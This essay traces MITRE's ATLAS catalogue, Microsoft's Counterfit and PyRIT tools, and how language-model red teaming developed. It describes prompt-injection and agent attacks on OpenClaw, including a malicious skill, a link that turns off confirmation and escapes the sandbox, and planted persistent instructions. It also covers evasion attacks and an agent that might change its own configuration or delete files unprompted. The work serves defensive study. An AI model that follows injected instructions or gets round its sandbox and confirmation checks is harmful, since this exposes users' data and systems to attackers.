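In June 2021, eight months after the first release, MITRE relaunched the threat matrix as ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). The original was a table with a few pages of text in a code repository, while ATLAS has its own website and a structured database. MITRE still updates ATLAS.

### From a table to a database

MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), the first entry in the new change log, reports 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique) and 13 case studies. The 2020 matrix had seven tactics and, by December of that year, 11 case studies. Fourteen of the 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, so the matrix now had columns for aims that the first version had left out, such as credential access.

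AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are the two tactics unique to ATLAS, according to Akto, a company that sells AI security software. The first covers how an attacker gains the ability to query or copy a model. The second covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model and using it to design adversarial examples. The 2020 matrix split this work between its reconnaissance and evasion columns.

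For the rest of 2021 the tactics and techniques stayed the same, and MITRE mostly improved the links between entries. In July it added downloadable layers that highlight each case's techniques on the matrix. (The change-log entry, MITRE's *July 2022* (2022), has the wrong year in its heading, as its version numbers show.) In October, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), it added examples from the case studies to each technique's page. It also added two new cases, one on antimalware neural networks and one on backdoors in the models inside mobile apps. None of the seven original cases had involved a backdoored model.

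In March 2022 MITRE rewrote the material from ATT&CK to suit machine learning and gave it ATLAS identifiers (MITRE, *March 2022*, 2022). The number of tactics fell from 16 to 12, presumably because MITRE had no machine-learning techniques to put under the other four. Submitted case studies still had to meet the 2020 conditions, including that the target be a production or commercial system.

MITRE was less strict about techniques. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2022) says that the catalogue draws on real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research". In 2020, Microsoft and MITRE had claimed to list only behaviour that worked against production systems. ATLAS openly included laboratory attacks, but did not label them separately until 2025.

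### How an entry fits together

MITRE distributes all of ATLAS in one machine-readable file. Its two main parts are the matrix, which lists tactics, techniques and mitigations (countermeasures), and a list of case studies, according to a copy of the documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms. MITRE also publishes the data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, so that companies can load it into their existing security tools.

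CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps copies of the techniques' records. Each record is short and contains an identifier, a description, the tactic the technique belongs to and a link to the website. If one technique prepares for another, its description refers to the second. For example, according to the description of searching a victim's published research, an attacker can use the findings to train a more realistic stand-in model. The description links to the technique for doing so.

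Case study AML.CS0048 shows how the parts connect. It concerns OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, an AI agent that runs on a user's own devices, takes requests through messaging apps and acts in other applications for the user. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to anyone on the internet. PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, classifies the case as an exercise, names the target and the actor, and breaks the attack into ten steps with ten techniques.

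In one of these steps, O'Reilly read the agent's configuration file, which gave him credentials for the applications connected to it. This matches the technique "Credentials from AI Agent Configuration", under the tactic of credential access. MITRE's report on OpenClaw (2026) lists three mitigations for this technique and a closely related one, all of which restrict the permissions of the agent or its tools. An analyst can therefore go from the case to the technique, and from there to a countermeasure or to other cases involving the same technique. The 2020 matrix did not include countermeasures.

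### Growth since 2021

The counts up to version 5.0.0 come from MITRE's change log. For later versions, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives figures for November 2025 that it attributes to the change log, and Akto gives the same figures. The highest counts are for version 5.5.0, in ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes*.

| Date | Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Source |
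|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 2.0.0 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 | MITRE |
| October 2021 | 2.2.0 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 | MITRE |
| March 2022 | 3.0.0 | 12 | 33 | 17 | – | 15 | MITRE |
| September 2025 | 5.0.0 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 | 5.1.0 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| 2026 | 5.5.0 | 16 | 97 | 58 | – | – | ThreatConnect |

Secondary sources don't all agree on the counts. A reference page titled *MITRE ATLAS* gives the November 2025 counts for version 5.4.0, which came out in February 2026. Its count of 42 case studies, at least, is almost certainly out of date. MITRE numbers its cases from zero, so the fifteenth, in October 2021, was AML.CS0014, and the 42nd would be AML.CS0041. The OpenClaw cases of early 2026 run up to AML.CS0051, which makes 52 in all unless MITRE skipped some numbers or withdrew some cases.

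These counts are a poor measure of how often people attack models, because they depend heavily on how many people write entries. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit one MITRE project, Secure AI, with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies since 2024. They thank 16 contributing organisations, including five banks and several security companies, but Microsoft is the only leading developer of general-purpose models among them. Like the matrix's original readers, most of the contributors therefore have to protect systems that contain somebody else's model.

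### The maturity label

Version 5.0.0 gave each technique a maturity level for the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

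By these definitions, the corruption of the Tay chatbot would count as realized and Microsoft's search for adversarial examples in the Azure exercise as demonstrated. The 2020 matrix gave both a cell, just as it did for techniques without any published case. The label now distinguishes them, and since a 2026 update readers can filter the matrix by it. The lowest level is for techniques that have only worked in research, which contradicts Akto's claim that every technique documented in ATLAS traces to something that actually happened.

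The maturity label still doesn't show how common an attack is. A single incident makes a technique "realized", however rarely attackers use it. Criminals don't report their successes, so a technique they use quietly may also remain "demonstrated" for years. MITRE's OpenClaw report nevertheless recommends maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". That is better than nothing, but it doesn't provide the numbers missing from the 2020 matrix.

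### Language models and agents

By 2025 ATLAS had entries for language models. The most important is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attacker either types the instructions to the model (direct injection) or hides them in something the model will read, such as a web page (indirect injection).

Prompt injection is more serious when the model is an agent, because an attacker may be able to make it send email or delete files. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, had published an open-source matrix of attacks on them, and worked with MITRE to adapt the techniques for ATLAS. Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques for agents and language models. In "AI Agent Context Poisoning", for example, an attacker plants text in an agent's memory to influence what it does later.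 In "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", the attacker gets the agent to send data out with its own tools. MITRE also renamed an older technique, "LLM Plugin Compromise", as "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

These techniques have little in common with the mathematics of evasion. The attacker needs only text that the agent will read and follow, and doesn't have to compute gradients or limit the size of a change to the input.

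The first update of 2026 included five more techniques that Zenity helped shape. One, "AI Agent Clickbait", covers web pages designed to get an AI browser to click a link or copy malicious code. Another, "AI Service API", came from the SesameOp case, in which attackers controlled a hidden program on a victim's computer through OpenAI's Assistants API, so their commands looked like ordinary traffic to an AI service.

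SesameOp doesn't fit ATLAS's description very well. Cunningham and Dotter define the catalogue as covering techniques "targeting AI-enabled systems", but SesameOp targeted an ordinary computer, and the AI service it used worked as designed. Canton Ferrer at Facebook would have called it a misuse. SesameOp's inclusion shows that ATLAS has some room for harm done with a working AI system, at least when an intruder uses the system in a break-in.

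### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE published its OpenClaw report on 9 February 2026, 15 days after the first case it describes. The report covers O'Reilly's exposed control panels and three attacks.

The first used a "skill", an add-on that gives OpenClaw a new ability. Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and uploaded it to ClawdHub, a public registry of skills. The prompt could get the agent to run the attacker's code on the user's computer, so the skill didn't have to break into anything. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. That number may overstate how many people were exposed, since the researchers had also exploited flaws in an API to make the skill look trustworthy.

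The next attack needed only one click on a link. The malicious web page sent commands to the OpenClaw program on the visitor's machine, changed the agent's settings so that it no longer asked for confirmation, and broke out of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent. The attacker could then run commands directly on the computer. Like the Proofpoint flaw, this one has a CVE number because a programmer can fix it in a particular version of the software.

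In the last case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put an indirect prompt injection on a web page. The text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control the model, so the model treated it as legitimate and ran a program without asking the user. The program then added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts that let an attacker send it new orders from a remote server.

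MITRE drew the four attacks as paths on one graph and found that the recurring techniques were prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques "chokepoints", since a defender who blocks one interrupts several attacks. Prioritizing them is sensible, but Sundar's claim that adversaries rely on them goes beyond the evidence, because security researchers carried out all four attacks within about ten days and criminals may prefer other techniques.

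In the report, the mitigations column reads "Still Under Investigation" for changes to an agent's configuration, which is one of the chokepoints. The entry is the same for malicious links and escapes from the sandbox, so MITRE had no countermeasure to recommend yet for most of the steps in the one-click attack.

MITRE's headline finding, "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", is difficult to reconcile with its table, which lists 14 techniques without marking the new ones. At least eight of them were in ATLAS before the investigation, including context poisoning, credential harvesting and prompt injection, so at most six could be new. Perhaps MITRE counted sub-techniques differently, or counted techniques that were new to its analysis of OpenClaw rather than to the catalogue.

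OpenClaw's developers also use ATLAS, and their public threat model refers contributors to the ATLAS website and data. However, OpenClaw's list of out-of-scope reports includes exposure to the public internet and prompt injections that don't get past a security boundary. The first exclusion would rule out O'Reilly's finding. The developers apparently regard an open control panel as the user's mistake, while MITRE treats it as the start of an attack, and both descriptions can be correct.

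### Harm without an attacker

MITRE's report stresses that OpenClaw can make decisions and act without continuous human oversight, but every path the report describes begins with an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* mentions the worry that OpenClaw agents with too many permissions delete users' files on their own.

ATLAS has no proper place for an accident such as an AI agent deleting the wrong folder. A tactic in ATLAS is an adversary's aim, and an accident has no adversary. The nearest technique is "Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which Zenity describes as something "bad actors" do with an agent's tools, although the command and the lost files could be identical in an accident. The rule for case studies would also exclude accidents, because it requires an attack that exploits a vulnerability.

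An analyst could extend the matrix by treating the agent itself as the adversary. An agent could in principle escape its sandbox or change its own configuration without being told to, and the existing techniques would describe those actions quite well. But the analyst would have to name the agent's aim to choose a tactic, and the actions alone may not reveal one.

A company that follows ATLAS may also be partly protected against accidents, because some of the countermeasures work against both accidents and attacks. For example, MITRE recommends that a human approve destructive actions, which would stop a mistaken deletion as well as a malicious one. However, the catalogue does not cover how often agents cause accidents or under what conditions.

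Attacks are also harder to distinguish from accidents with agents than they were with spam filters. According to MITRE, OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in its memory without distinguishing their sources. If an agent acts on an old memory and deletes something, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an attacker planted the instruction or the agent misunderstood its owner, and therefore whether the incident belongs in ATLAS.

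## Counterfit, a tool for automated attacks on models

An analyst who finds an attack in ATLAS still needs software to try it on her own company's models. Microsoft released a tool for this, Counterfit, on 3 May 2021, a month before MITRE relaunched the matrix. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021) described it as a command-line program for automated attacks at scale. According to Microsoft, it began as a set of scripts, each written to attack one model, and grew into a general tool for attacking many. Anyone can download and change the code for free.

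### The libraries beneath it

Counterfit relies mostly on attacks that other people had already programmed. The user types short commands, and Counterfit carries them out by calling a library of attacks. The first release came with two libraries. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), contains attacks and defences for classifiers built with any of nine common machine-learning packages. TextAttack, which Morris, Lifland and colleagues presented in *TextAttack* (2020), does a similar job for models that process text. Both came after CleverHans, a library that Papernot, Faghri and colleagues documented in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

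These libraries are meant for researchers and developers, who are used to writing Python. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, more often use programs such as Metasploit, where they pick a target and a ready-made attack, set a few options and type "run". Counterfit copies this routine and much of Metasploit's vocabulary, so a tester can attack a model without knowing the mathematics.

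### A run on a picture classifier

Embrace the Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* describes a complete run of the tool. The blog's author had a classifier that distinguished pictures of huskies from all other pictures, and he wanted it to classify a picture of a plush rabbit as a husky.

He first defined the target in a template file that Counterfit generates, filling in the type of input (colour images of 128 by 128 pixels) and the possible outputs, "husky" and "not_husky". He also loaded 1,316 sample images and wrote a short function that takes an image and returns the model's confidence in each output. His function called a copy of the model on the same computer, but it could also have sent the image to a web service. In a quick test, the model gave the rabbit 2 per cent for "husky" and 98 per cent for "not_husky".

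Next he chose an attack, HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's final label and therefore works with black-box access. HopSkipJump draws random images until the model gives one a wrong label. It moves this image towards the original until the label is about to flip back, sends slightly different copies to the model to find the best direction for the next step, takes that step and repeats the process. The image gets closer to the original over successive rounds, so more queries usually result in a less visible change.

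The author kept the default parameters, which included a maximum of 50 rounds, a maximum of 1,000 test queries for each estimate of the direction, and no specific wrong label as a target. With only two labels, any error on the rabbit would mean labeling it a husky. He typed "run" and soon had an adversarial example. The alteration was clearly visible, but he thought other settings would probably give a better picture.

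### Reading the log

A demo in Counterfit's own files, which Microsoft's Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda revised, includes the log of a similar attack on a classifier of handwritten digits:

| Entry in the log | Value |
|---|---|
| Successes | 1 of 1 |
| Original label | 5 (99.9% confidence) |
| Label after the attack | 3 (99.8% confidence) |
| Time | 7.6 seconds |
| Total queries | 24,552 |

The attack made more than 1,000 queries even though the "max_eval" parameter was set to 1,000, because that parameter limits each estimate, not the whole attack. The total is consistent with a method that makes 100 × √t test queries in round t. These add up to about 23,900 over 50 rounds, which leaves roughly 13 queries a round for moving the image. On that schedule, even the last round needs only about 707 test queries, so the limit of 1,000 never took effect. A tester who wants to use fewer queries can start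 by reducing the number of rounds.

Counterfit can also print "success" after an attack has failed. In a sample log from Microsoft's *Public internal CF updates to public*, the notes to version 1.1.0, HopSkipJump failed to find a misclassified random image to start from and reported "attack failed". The next message was "success: Attack completed", which evidently means only that the program had finished. Microsoft's automatic check for a classifier of satellite images searched only for the word "success:", so it would have passed after a failed attack. The checks for the digits and for credit card fraud also searched for "1/1" in the results.

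### What a success rate means

One altered digit is an anecdote, so testers usually attack many inputs and report a rate:

success rate = images misclassified within the limits / images the model got right before the attack.

Suppose that a tester attacks 100 images that the model had classified correctly. She allows 1,000 queries for each image and discards any result in which a pixel has changed by more than 10 per cent of its range. The model misclassifies 60 of the images. She repeats the test with stricter limits. The numbers are invented.

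| Queries allowed per image | Largest permitted change per pixel | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 60 |
| 250 | 10% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 25 |
| 250 | 5% | 8 |

The model is the same in every row, so "60 per cent" means little without the limits. The threat model determines which row matters. If the service blocks an account after 250 queries, the tester might prefer the second row, unless an attacker can open four accounts. If nobody looks at the images, as with many automated uploads, even the 10 per cent limit is too strict.

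These figures don't measure how often the model would be wrong in ordinary use, where nobody has searched for the worst alteration. A different attack or a few thousand more queries might also succeed on the other 40 images. An attacker who needs to get only one image through, no matter which, will probably succeed even under the strictest limits in the table. Small differences between tests are unreliable too. If the company repairs the model and the attack then succeeds on 55 of 100 new images instead of 60, the drop could easily be due to chance.

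### What Microsoft used it for

Microsoft listed three uses for Counterfit. Red teams could start from the ready-made attacks and connect the tool to their other hacking tools. Companies could regularly scan their models with the same attacks to set a baseline and check whether repairs were working. Data scientists could use the logs to understand how their models fail. Microsoft's red team routinely used Counterfit to automate techniques from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and replay them against the company's live services. It was also trying the tool on models still in development.

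The May announcement promised attacks to "evade and steal AI models", but when Microsoft updated Counterfit in December 2021, it described the first release as providing evasion attacks. Embrace the Red had also found that evasion seemed to be the focus. Stealing models probably became practical only with the update, which added model extraction, model inversion and membership inference. The update also added attacks that use a model's internals, and support for web pages and Windows programs as inputs.

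Another addition was AugLy, a Facebook library that makes ordinary edits to pictures. Microsoft's *Counterfit*, the tool's current documentation, lists 50 attacks on images. By my count, 31 are such edits, including cropping, blurring, and adding an emoji or stripes. Users had got past Instagram's nudity filter with a trick much like the stripes. AugLy let testers try both computed changes and the crude ones that, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, real attackers prefer.

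Counterfit works by sending inputs to a finished model, so its documentation lists no poisoning attacks, the kind that organisations in Microsoft's survey feared most. It also can't carry out the break-in that opened the Azure exercise. Microsoft itself warned in December that relying too much on academic attacks "oversimplifies the problem in practice".

Matilda Rhode, a security researcher at Airbus whom Microsoft quoted when it released Counterfit, said it was also difficult to tell which changes to a model's inputs an attacker could make in the real world. Counterfit's practice model for credit card fraud takes 30 numbers for each transaction. An attack counts as a success when altering these numbers makes a fraudulent payment look legitimate, but a thief may be unable to make a payment that produces the altered numbers.

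### Success as a change of label

Before the husky attack could start, the blog's author had to list every output the model could give. Counterfit needs this list because it automatically checks, thousands of times in a run, whether an attack has worked. It compares the label of the altered input with the original label or, in a targeted attack, with the label the attacker wants. The comparison with the original label implements the condition f(x + d) ≠ f(x) from the first section.

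Checking whether the label has changed is an excellent test for a classifier. The labels are few and known in advance, two people who run the comparison will always agree, and it takes almost no effort. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a model rates the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99 per cent confidence, but rates it as negative when "Spotless" replaces "Perfect". A program can detect that change, but a person still has to decide that the two phrases mean the same thing.

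TextAttack can also attack models that write text, such as translation programs. Every attack in the library has a "goal function", a rule for judging from the model's output whether the attack has worked. One goal function for translation requires every word of the output to change. Another requires a low BLEU score, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. Both compare the output with a text that the tester already has.

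With a chatbot there is usually no such text. Suppose a tester wants to know whether she can get a chatbot to write a threatening letter. If she counts any change in the reply as success, nearly every attempt will succeed, because a chatbot may word its answer differently each time it is asked the same question. She could instead require one particular letter, but almost no reply would match it word for word. A rule that searches for threatening words would miss a polite threat and flag a refusal that repeats the request. Someone or something therefore has to judge from the reply's meaning whether it is a threatening letter.

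Jailbreaks also don't need a limit on the size of the change. An attacker can write anything, at any length, because nobody else has to find the text convincing.

### PyRIT

Microsoft's red team began testing generative systems, which produce text or images, in 2022. The scripts it wrote for this work became PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which the company released in February 2024. Microsoft (2024) wrote that Counterfit still had value for traditional models but "did not meet our needs" for generative ones. It explained that the same input can lead to different outputs, that generative systems vary widely in design, and that a red team now has to look for unfair or false content as well as security failures.

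PyRIT replaces the fixed comparison with a separate component called a scorer. A scorer can be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model that reads the reply and answers a question about it (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024). The answer can be true or false, a number on a scale such as 1 to 100, or a category such as a type of harmful content. The tester chooses or writes the question, and might use one scorer to look for threats and another to check whether the chatbot refused.

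The score can also guide the attack. In a conversation of several turns, one language model writes a message, the target replies, the scorer judges the reply, and the first model uses that judgment to write its next message. HopSkipJump similarly uses labels to choose its next step, but those labels are always the target model's actual output, whereas a scorer can misjudge a reply.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game in which the player tries to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The scorer checked whether the reply contained a password. In one published conversation, the chatbot gave the password as COLOLOCO and the scorer returned "true", although the paper gives the real password as COCOLOCO. In another, the scorer accepted WAVELENGTH with one E missing. The first error may be a misprint, and a person could guess both passwords from these answers.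 But a direct comparison with the correct password would have rejected both, so that older kind of test is still better when the tester knows the correct output.

Microsoft's team also used PyRIT to test Phi-3, a series of small language models, before their release. The testers spent six weeks covering 15 categories of harm, each with a scorer that had its own instructions. The developers then retrained the models on what the testers had found, and the share of harmful replies fell in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues warn that the percentages are inflated because the red team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful answers. Like the 60 images out of 100, the figures are useful for comparing versions under the same test, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would get harmful replies.

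PyRIT has kept growing, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* page in the Python package index describes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface in addition to the programming framework. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, praised the tool's scoring and logging in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* but found it weaker at tracking an AI agent's state and analysing behaviour over long periods. This is plausible, since an agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look harmless to a scorer.

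### Whether Counterfit is still maintained

Counterfit appears to be dormant, though Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced its retirement. According to Ecosyste.ms, as of March 2025 the code had last changed on 4 October 2023, almost two and a half years after the project began, and 24 reported issues were open. The documentation still lists the version as 1.1.0 and describes support for Windows and macOS as "a work in progress".

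Such tools often stop being maintained. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 of them in January 2026 and counted a project as inactive if nobody had changed its main code for 180 days. Only five were active, and CleverHans was among the 22 inactive ones. By the same rule, Counterfit was inactive when Ecosyste.ms checked it. An inactive program may still run, but a change to ART, TextAttack or the packages they depend on could break Counterfit.

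## What later testing of language models took over

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which kept its name, its leader and some of its methods, is the clearest link between the security work before 2022 and the later testing of language models. The link is harder to establish at other companies, because a company can call its tests "red teaming" without having learned from the people who used the term earlier.

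### Microsoft's team from 2021 to 2024

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) review more than 80 operations their team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, meaning flaws in the software around a model. Over the following years it tested more often for harmful content, such as hate speech and child abuse material. The paper's chart of yearly shares shows that these tests, which it calls safety tests, grew relative to security tests. The team still kept looking for ways to steal data or run code on a company's servers.

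The team dates itself to 2018, but most of its experience comes from the period after ChatGPT. In *AIRT Wrapped*, Bryan (2024), one of the team's leads, put the previous year's total at about 100 systems and reported that the team had doubled in size. The paper's total since 2021 is only a little over 100 products. If the two counts measure the same thing, the team tested nearly all of those products in about a year.

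The tests for harmful content also had a separate origin. Even at Microsoft, the present practice came from two groups, only one of which was a security team. According to Ray's July 2024 Microsoft article, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, Siva Kumar formed the red team in the traditional way, from cybersecurity experts. Another group, under Forough Poursabzi, studied whether generative models could harm people, on purpose or through faults unnoticed in training. The two groups then joined and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others.

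There is good evidence that Microsoft's testing of language models grew out of its earlier work on machine learning security. Siva Kumar and Dheekonda, who had worked on Counterfit, wrote the 2025 paper with Bullwinkel and 23 others. Anderson and Pearce were not among them, but one of the paper's eight lessons, "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system", comes from a paper that Anderson wrote with Apruzzese and others. The evidence in that earlier paper was about phishing pages, so Microsoft's extension of the lesson to language models rests mainly on the team's own experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that jailbreaks written by hand circulate much more widely on internet forums than the strings of characters that gradient methods produce.

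The team also kept its way of choosing what to attack. In 2021 it asked a product's builders for their worst nightmare and tried to make it happen. The 2025 paper recommends starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. Unlike the original group, half of which built defensive tools, the later team only identifies risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams.

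Bryan divides the team's work into three kinds. "Full stack" testing covers the whole system and uses traditional security skills. "Adversarial ML" uses methods from the research literature. "Prompt injection" focuses on a model's inputs and outputs, with harmful content as the main concern. The Azure exercise had combined full-stack testing with adversarial machine learning. Prompt injection had only a small precedent, in the racist and rude text that Pearce's team had got from early language models.

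One later operation was structured much like the Azure exercise. The testers began with reconnaissance, using prompts in a language rare in training data to find out which internal functions the product had. They then hid instructions in material the model would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. Running the script sent users' private data out of the system. The Azure testers had used a valid account to reach the model, but here the testers did everything up to the final step with text.

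Models on their own were a minority of what Microsoft's red team tested. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the shares as 45 per cent apps and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent copilots (assistants built into other software).

### The threat-model scheme

Microsoft's team describes each finding under the same headings. The table applies them to an exercise on a model that reads images and text.

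| Heading | What it records | The image exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | A model that takes images and text |
| Actor | The person the testers play | A hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages, the methods and the exact steps | Write harmful instructions on an image and send it to the model |
| Weakness | What made the attack possible | Too little safety training |
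| Impact | The resulting harm | Illegal content |

The model usually refused the testers' typed requests but often complied when the same kind of request was part of a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no success rate.

The team gives ATLAS numbers for two techniques, AML.T0040 for access to the model through its API and AML.T0051 for prompt injection. These numbers are much better evidence of influence than a shared word, because the team can only have got them from the ATLAS catalogue. The team uses the ATT&CK and ATLAS categories for security harms, such as stolen data, but for harmful content it uses categories it worked out with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. In the image exercise, it therefore uses ATLAS to describe how the testers got past the model's safeguards and Microsoft's own policy to define the harm.

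The scheme also drops the assumption, on which both catalogues depend, that the actor is an adversary. The actor can be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Microsoft (2025) mentions a case study of how chatbots respond to people in distress, which fits neither catalogue because such a person is not attacking anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues map their findings to ATT&CK and ATLAS only "whenever possible".

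### The founding documents of language-model testing

Three documents did much to establish how developers test language models: Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023) and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Shevlane and colleagues (2023). If these documents drew on the security teams, there should be some evidence of it in who did the testing or how they did it.

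*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In the 2022 exercise, which the paper lists under Claude 1, Anthropic paid crowdworkers by the hour to provoke harmful replies. The workers had limited time and could reach the model only through an API. Anthropic released 38,961 of the workers' attacks so that others could use them to test their own models.

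The crowdworkers had a broad aim, in the hope that they would try many different things, but some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A security red team has a narrower task, which is to play a particular kind of attacker with particular means. The crowdworkers' method looks more like the routine collection of training data in machine learning than like Microsoft's Azure exercise.

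OpenAI chose its testers for GPT-4 for their subject knowledge. These testers had fewer limits on time and computing power than crowdworkers, and the results of early rounds determined where they looked next. This resembles the cycle of attack and repair that Biggio and Roli had recommended to designers in 2017, but any careful tester might arrive at it on their own. If the experts included people from computer security, they may have brought some of their habits with them, but those habits would have come from the security profession in general, not from the teams that had attacked classifiers.

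The first section described Shevlane and colleagues' proposal for testing what models could do. Feffer and colleagues summarise them as wanting evaluations and strong security measures to complement red teaming. This summary places capability evaluation beside red teaming without presenting either as a development of the other.

Research on conversation programs was another source of methods, at least for a test of DeepMind's language model Gopher in which one language model wrote the attacks on another. Feffer and colleagues explain that such tests rely on a classifier to recognise offensive replies, and that researchers train it on existing collections such as the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

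The founding documents, then, describe testers and methods that have little in common with those of the earlier security teams, although both use the term "red team". This comparison doesn't cover the documents' citations. A reference to Microsoft or MITRE would show that someone had read their work, but it would be weak evidence that the work had changed the testing. The shared term is even weaker evidence, since the US military was using it by the 1960s and computer security had adopted it long before anyone attacked a chatbot.

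The separation between AI red teams and cyber red teams lasted. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports a literature review that found the two worked mostly independently, with their own researchers, resources and conferences.

One exception is the public test of language models that the AI Village organised in 2023 at the hacker conference DEF CON. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call it the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. The venue and organisers came from the security field, but the format was close to Anthropic's, with a crowd of volunteers, short sessions and access only through an API.

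Mikel Rodriguez may be a more direct link. He is the first author of *A framework for evaluating emerging cyberattack capabilities of AI* (2025), which *From Firewalls to Frontiers* cites. He appears to be the same Mikel Rodriguez who directed machine-learning research at MITRE and defended the decision to list only known attacks in its threat matrix. If so, someone who helped make a catalogue of attacks on models later studied how models could help attackers. The paper came out two years after the founding documents, so it can't show that those documents drew on MITRE.

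### Anthropic's map of misuse

A frontier developer has since used a threat matrix to classify malicious activity by its users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarized what each account had done, extracted the tactics and techniques, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 actions covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

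The total works out at 16.7 actions per account, very close to the 16 different techniques that the median account used. Anthropic therefore seems to have counted each technique once per account, however often the user came back to it, so an "action" here probably doesn't mean one request to the model.

| Use of the model | Accounts | Share of the 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tools for an attack | 574 | 69% |
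| Malware development, a part of the above | 560 | 67% |
| Disguising files or information | about 538 | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | about 465 | 55.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another (lateral movement) | 54 | 6.5% |

Here the model is the attacker's tool rather than the target, as it was in the 2020 threat matrix, and the victims are people and companies whose computers may have nothing to do with AI. Anthropic recorded this using ATT&CK, the framework on which the machine-learning catalogues were based, instead of the catalogues themselves. That choice makes sense because breaking into a computer with code written by a language model is still an intrusion. It also limits the method to cyberattacks, since ATT&CK has no entries for fake news or help with a biological weapon.

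All 13,873 actions fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but Anthropic had selected the 832 accounts because it knew enough about them to do the mapping. Accounts that it never noticed, or whose behaviour was hard to classify, could include actions that do not fit.

Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, adding up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high-risk account. This finding may be partly circular, because they describe lateral movement as one of the most heavily weighted activities in their scoring.

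They found that the matrix leaves out some of what makes an account risky. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers built a system around Claude Code, its programming agent, and let it carry out large parts of the operation by itself. The campaign got the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques from 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the score.

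ATT&CK has a cell for each thing the agent did, but none for choosing the next step and linking the steps without a person. Guru and colleagues want new categories for this and say that Anthropic is discussing them with MITRE.

A filled cell also doesn't show how much the model helped. Someone who asked Claude for malware might have managed with just a search engine, or might have been unable to make it without Claude. The risk score includes an estimate of the model's contribution, but Guru and colleagues don't compare these users with similar attackers who had no model.

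### The complaint that AI testers took too little

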